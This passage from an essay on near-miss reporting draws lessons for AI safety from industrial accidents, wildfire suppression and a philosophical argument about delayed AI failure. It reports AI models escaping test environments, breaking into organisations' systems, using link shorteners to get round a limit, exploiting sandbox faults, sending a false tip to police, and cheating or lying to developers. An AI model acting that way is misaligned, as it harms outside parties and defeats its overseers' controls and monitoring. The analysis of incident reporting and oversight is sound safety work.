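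California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes slightly further. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This can be a near miss, since nobody has to be hurt, but the deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

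Little in Anthropic's October report would clearly have met these definitions. The false tip injured nobody, and the use of link shorteners to get round a limit involved no obvious deception of Anthropic. The break-ins might have met them, depending on how much they harmed the organisations' systems. The public therefore seems to know about these near misses mostly because a company chose to publish them. Other developers may have seen the same behaviour and not reported it, or may never have looked for it.

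### A proposal for near-miss reporting

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes that organisations using AI should routinely collect near misses. Staff would have an easy way to report them and protection for doing so. The organisation would follow set procedures to turn reports into new tests, interface changes or better guidance for operators. Developers and users would share a set of incident categories and a database of incidents, and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done.

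One argument for learning from near misses is that users stop checking an AI system that is nearly always right. Severe failures are too rare to keep them checking, so they may start again only after a disaster. Users who see near misses could learn sooner that they need to check.

Some of the measures they suggest would fill gaps in the public databases. One is the number of unauthorised attempts to use a tool per 1,000 uses, which can't be calculated from the databases because they don't record total uses. Another is the share of an AI model's errors that lead to irreversible actions. In the model of accidents used earlier, the first measure is close to r_k, the frequency of a kind of event. The second is a rough guide to s_k, the chance that one such event becomes a catastrophe, though most irreversible actions are not catastrophic.

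They also suggest planting errors to see whether human reviewers catch them. Suppose a company plants 50 errors among an AI system's outputs and reviewers find 30, or 60 percent. If the reviewers also find 90 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 150 real errors, of which they missed about 60. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, but it estimates how many errors went unreported, which no incident database can do.

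The number of near misses that staff report is harder to use because, as with workplace injuries, it also depends on how willing people are to report them. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the measures as illustrative and not yet validated, and they warn of extra work for reviewers and risks to privacy. The paper offers a reasonable plan but no new data, and the value of such work in AI has not yet been shown.

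Anthropic's experience gives some support to the idea that minor accidents can teach us how to prevent catastrophic ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's recent internal tests that found various faults in the isolation of its test environments. Models had used some of these faults, but none had led to an outside system being compromised. In aviation or nuclear power, these would be ordinary near misses. Anthropic could look for more of them only because it had kept the transcripts.

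### Whether warnings lead to action

A warning shot is a survivable failure that shows people a larger danger of the same kind. Records of near misses are useful only if somebody acts on them, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will. *Will there be warning shots?*, their August 2025 online supplement to their book, lists cases of AI models cheating, lying to developers and trying to escape in laboratory tests. They recall that some people in 2010 thought a single such event would make the world take notice, but they describe the actual response as "a collective shrug".

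Some writers doubt that minor AI incidents will teach people how to prevent catastrophes. They argue that early warnings come in their least worrying form, rarely and in contrived settings, so there is always an innocent explanation. By the time a model misbehaves a little more seriously, people are used to such reports. These writers also think a real disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI system, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, companies might argue that they needed to build smarter models that were harder to trick.

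Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn much from failures they don't understand. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare. In their 2026 investigations, Anthropic's researchers went further by rerunning an incident under changed conditions and publishing the transcript. But they didn't find a cause as specific as damaged wiring, and their remedy again included more training.

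The events of 2026 give other reasons to doubt that organisations dismiss such incidents. The break-ins were real and made the news. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved teams to other work until they had met security conditions, and that it and OpenAI were pausing some training or slowing some releases. Anthropic built a monitor to block attempts to escape a test environment. The UK institute stopped leaving internet access on by default. Each of these changes was a response to a particular failure and had some downside for the organisation that made it.

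It is less clear that the incidents caused the wider calls to slow AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter appeared on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure. OpenAI's agents had escaped earlier that month, so some signatories may have had that in mind, but the letter was mainly about how fast AI might begin to improve itself. Amodei's call in September came after the disclosures and also drew on concerns about speed. Rapid progress may have produced both the incidents and the calls.

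This would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a shock leads to action mainly when people in power already wanted to act. Their example is the American officials who used the September 11 attacks as a reason to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. On this view, near misses in 2026 had some effect because many people inside the companies were already worried. The companies' commitment is still limited, and Axios wrote that "neither is stopping" after it listed the pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

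## How preventing minor accidents can raise the risk of large ones

Most of the sceptics so far have argued that preventing minor accidents does little to prevent catastrophes, but others argue that it can make them more likely. Managers who concentrate on small harms may overlook large hazards, and staff may learn to hide what goes wrong. People who rarely see a failure may lose the skill to handle one. A danger may also build up while nothing goes wrong, as dead wood does in a forest without small fires. There is good evidence that all of these things happen, but much less evidence that they raise the total risk.

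### What managers pay attention to

Managers have limited time and tend to spend it on what their company measures. BP's executives took a falling injury rate at Texas City as a reason not to step in. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, notes that nobody in the airline industry would make this mistake, because they all know that an airline's lost-time injury rate doesn't show how safely it flies.

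According to Hopkins, in *Management walk-arounds*, the executives who visited the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 arrived about seven hours before the blowout and were still touring the rig when it happened. During those hours there were several signs that oil and gas were forcing their way up the well. Hopkins uses the visit to discuss how visiting managers too often take safety to mean slips, trips and falls.

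Hopkins's *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* describes how BP tried to learn from Texas City by starting to track leaks of hazardous material and compare them across its sites. This was a sensible measure for a refinery but gave managers little information about the risk of a blowout. Wells often give off some gas during drilling, and one witness had become "somewhat immune" to the rig's gas alerts. A blowout usually follows a kick, an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. About a month before the disaster, the crew took 33 minutes to notice a kick. On the night of the disaster they took about 40 minutes, and by then it was too late. Norway and Australia required companies to report kicks, but the United States did not.

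Hopkins's remedy is to count events that are both frequent and relevant to the hazard, such as kicks across a whole company or failures of the cement that seals a well. Cement failures started 18 of the 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico between 1992 and 2006.

These cases show managers watching one hazard while another got worse, but they don't show that watching the one caused the neglect of the other. If it usually did, companies with low injury rates should be worse at controlling lethal hazards, but Hallowell's group found in 2026 that they were better at it. Competition for attention may be more of a problem where pay depends on the injury rate, as at Texas City, where BP dropped process safety actions from its bonus formula.

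### Rewards for low numbers

Hopkins writes that when a measure affects pay, people first try to manage the measure itself. The simplest way is to discourage reporting, and another is to reclassify events as less serious. Even a gas leak can be reclassified, because someone has to estimate the weight of the escaped gas using the pressure, the size of the hole and how long the leak lasted.

Many injuries go unreported. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The two extremes are not directly comparable, because the lowest figure is for apprentice carpenters who did not tell their managers about an injury, and the highest is for nursing home workers with back pain who did not claim compensation.

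People are more likely to report serious harm than minor harm. In one Michigan study in the review, only 26 percent of workers with a diagnosed repetitive strain injury filed a claim, but 75 percent of those who missed more than a week of work did. The missing reports are therefore mostly of minor events, the ones companies hope to learn from.

The share of injuries that employers fail to record also varies with their safety climate. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites research on this by Probst and colleagues. Organisations with a poor safety climate failed to record 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent for those with a good one.

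The evidence that rewards cause this is mixed. In the survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, workers reported fewer injuries where employers disciplined people who got hurt. But Kyung and colleagues found that rewards for avoiding injury were associated with more reporting. This suggests that punishment may discourage reporting more than rewards do, though it is only one survey and seems to have covered rewards for workers rather than bonuses for managers.

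Underreporting could raise the risk of a catastrophe if workers who learn to keep quiet about a cut also keep quiet about a stuck valve. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Organisations can also encourage staff to report incidents instead of rewarding low incident counts. On Norway's main railways, the number of reported incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, while accidents stayed rare. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, suggest that there may have been more hazards, staff may have become better at spotting them, or staff may have been reporting things they would once have ignored. They could not determine which explanation was right, but a manager judged on the number of reported incidents would have looked almost six times worse in 2011 than in 2002.

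AI developers face a similar problem. Training a model on cases like those in a test can raise its score without changing the results of separate audits, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas.

### Running out of errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer through trial and error. He criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that people prove a new thing harmless before they try it. He thought old hazards would persist under that rule because nobody could test better alternatives. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had warned in an earlier book that people who no longer face a risk may be more vulnerable to it when conditions change.

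This argument doesn't apply to errors that nobody survives, and it is easy to overstate for smaller ones, because people can prevent injuries and still learn by trial and error. Pilots who report a near collision can teach other crews without anyone getting hurt, and a company that installs better guards on its machines can still record every time a hand touches a guard.

Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, argues that staff in very safe industries become "deskilled". As procedures cover more situations, staff meet fewer difficult ones and lose practice at improvising and at giving up one goal to save another. The accidents that remain are exceptional and unpredicted, and the organisation is less able to cope with them. Amalberti adds that an accident a company could have survived in its more dangerous early years may later destroy it, because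 the public has come to expect near-perfect safety.

Amalberti presents this mainly as a general argument, without data showing that such systems have more disasters as they become safer. The claim about exceptional accidents would be true even if safety measures prevented every accident people could foresee. If an airline prevents every kind of crash it has thought of, it will have fewer crashes, even though all the remaining ones will be of kinds it hasn't thought of.

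Norwegian railways provide better evidence that people come to rely on their protections. Between 2006 and 2011, drivers passed a stop signal almost 700 times a year. Many of these signals were faulty or had changed too late for the train to stop. None of the thousands of such events since 2000 had led to a collision, partly because most lines have automatic train control (ATC), which brakes the train if the driver does not. One driver used this backup as an ordinary brake, telling researchers that "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping".

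In March 2010, a set of empty container cars rolled out of the Alnabru freight yard and down to Oslo's harbour. An operator had mistakenly released the brakes in the track. A safety rule required a separate parking brake on any train left for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard followed it or knew about it. The yard had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident.

Drivers may have become less careful, but the accident rate per kilometre on Norwegian railways still fell by more than 80 percent between 1962 and 2011. The danger is greatest where a backup can fail without anyone noticing, because people then rely on protection they no longer have.

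Drills can replace some of the lost practice. BP and Transocean sometimes simulated a kick (a flow of oil or gas into the well) without warning, perhaps once a week, and timed the response of the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The crew still missed the real kick, so drills don't guarantee that a crew will notice one.

### Putting out small fires

Forest fires are the clearest case in which preventing small events could make large ones worse. Fire crews can easily put out a mild fire in damp weather, but they can do little about an extreme one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish two effects of this in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. The first is the well-known suppression paradox, in which wood that doesn't burn today remains as fuel and makes later fires harder to stop. They call the second the suppression bias. Because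 crews put out the mild fires, the fires that remain are mostly severe, even if the amount of fuel stays the same.

Kreider and colleagues studied the suppression bias in a simulation because people fight fires in almost every forest. They generated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, and ran each one under five policies, ranging from no suppression to maximum suppression, in which crews reach the fire within an hour. They repeated this at 25 levels of dryness and ran the whole simulation 40 times, for a total of 5 million fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of fuel. They tested every policy on the same fires, so any difference in results between policies came from suppression.

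One of the five was a "progressive" policy, in which crews let mild fires spread and concentrate on the more intense ones.

| Result in the simulation | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average severity, on a scale from 0 to 3 | – | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

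In the model, maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of each fire that burned at high severity. Average severity rose as much as it did from 102 years of climate change. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent when nobody fought the fires. Real American fires follow a similar pattern. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99 percent of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1 percent make up 98 percent of the burned area.

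Suppression still reduced the total area that burned, so the severely burned area can fall even when its share of the total rises. Suppose that 1,000 acres would burn without fire crews, 200 of them severely. If crews cut the total to 200 acres, 80 of them severely burned, the severe share doubles from 20 to 40 percent, but the severely burned area falls by more than half. The same is true of the imaginary chemical plant with 1,000 slips and 10 gas releases a year. Preventing every slip would raise the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 500, but the plant would have slightly fewer catastrophes.

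The suppression bias therefore changes what a typical fire is like without necessarily causing more severe burning. The suppression paradox could make burning more severe, because when crews put out a fire, the unburned fuel remains for the next one. The simulation leaves out this buildup because its fires don't affect those in later years. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative. It also means the simulation can't show when, if ever, the accumulated fuel would outweigh the benefit of putting fires out.

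Suppression did better in another simulation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a 2013 study of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent, with little difference between climate scenarios. The share burned by large fires also fell. Whether suppression backfires seems to depend on the landscape, how crews fight the fires and how many years researchers consider.

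The comparison with fire applies to other accidents only if small events use up what a large one needs. A small forest fire burns dead wood that could fuel a large one. A cut hand doesn't make an explosion less likely, and neither does a small gas leak if the plant keeps refilling the tank. For most of the accidents described so far, the only reason to let small ones happen is to learn from them.

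### The doomed climber

In AI, preventing minor accidents could let systems become more powerful before a large accident happens. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work could then be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so anyone who cares about her should refuse it and let her break a few bones now rather than die in a fall from higher up.

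The version about AI has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** an AI system will at some point fail.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

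If all four claims are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't extend it to sterile surgical instruments or aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make scalpels or aircraft more dangerous over time.

Here, "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument therefore applies to work on minor accidents only if that work also delays the first very large one. It doesn't imply that developers should leave minor faults, such as a false tip to the police, uncorrected.

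They consider three kinds of objection. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Supporters of mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under the climber. Those they call holists say we should look beyond the first failure. One holist thinks a worse first failure would teach people more, and another thinks the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. A third thinks that if the catastrophe is coming anyway, we should at least save people from smaller disasters before it.

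Cappelen and colleagues give three main answers, mostly to the first two groups. The first is bottlenecking: every safety measure depends on people, regulators or physical devices, none of which can be perfectly reliable. The second is the perfection barrier. A dart player finds it more than ten times as hard to hit the inner tenth of a bullseye as to hit the bullseye, and safety needs similar precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. The third is equilibrium fluctuation. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will still shift by chance, and a single bad moment is enough to cause a disaster. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, which makes the disaster worse the later Luthor gets ahead.

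They also use these points against the holist who hopes to learn from failure, and add that if help makes one climb end worse, it does the same for every later climb. They are less sure about the other holists, and agree that the case where catastrophe is coming anyway needs careful thought. They also concede that the climber might do well to accept handles fixed to the rock, which would help her climb higher but also let her slow her fall. Measures that make an AI system's failures less harmful, such as keeping it away from power stations, could work the same way.

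### If failure isn't certain

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose, for illustration, that without safety work AI fails early and kills 1 million people. With safety work, it may never fail, but if it does, it fails later and kills 5 million.

| | Chance of failure | Deaths if it fails | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 100% | 1 million | 1 million |
| Safety work that only delays failure | 100% | 5 million | 5 million |
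| Safety work that halves the chance | 50% | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| Safety work that cuts the chance to 10% | 10% | 5 million | 0.5 million |

With these figures, if failure is certain, safety work makes the damage five times greater. The work is worth doing only if it cuts the chance of failure below 20 percent, so only a large reduction defeats the argument. In general, for safety work to be worthwhile, the chance of failure has to fall by a larger factor than the damage rises.

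Bottlenecking makes failure certain only in the very long run. If human error keeps the risk at 1 percent a year, the chance of a failure is 63 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over five centuries. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance over a century is 0.1 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year, starting from 1 percent, the total chance never exceeds 2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall to zero, but they don't show that it must stay high.

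The argument also depends on what happens after an early failure. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI developers might carry on. Suppose an early disaster kills 1 million people, and a later one kills another 5 million unless the first leads people to prevent it. Even if safety work can't make failure any less likely, skipping it saves lives only if the early disaster has more than a one in five chance of preventing the later one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that people respond well to warning shots, would have reason to think that chance is low.

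They could also reject the argument because, if the first serious failure would kill everyone even without safety work, delaying it makes it no worse and gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the climber's case, since a fall from far above a fatal height is no worse than one from just above it. They think AI may be different because it could do worse things than kill everyone, such as torturing people forever.

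They also mention that safety work can backfire in a more ordinary way, because AI that seems safe attracts more money and so becomes dangerous sooner. Something similar could happen with minor accidents. The AI agent from earlier deletes the wrong files 1,000 times a year. If its developers prevent nine in ten of these mistakes, its owner may trust it with hospital records and power stations, where each mistake is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Even with a tenth as many mistakes, the agent would then be ten times as dangerous as before. The owner could avoid this by judging the agent on how it might fail in the new job instead of how rarely it failed in the old one.
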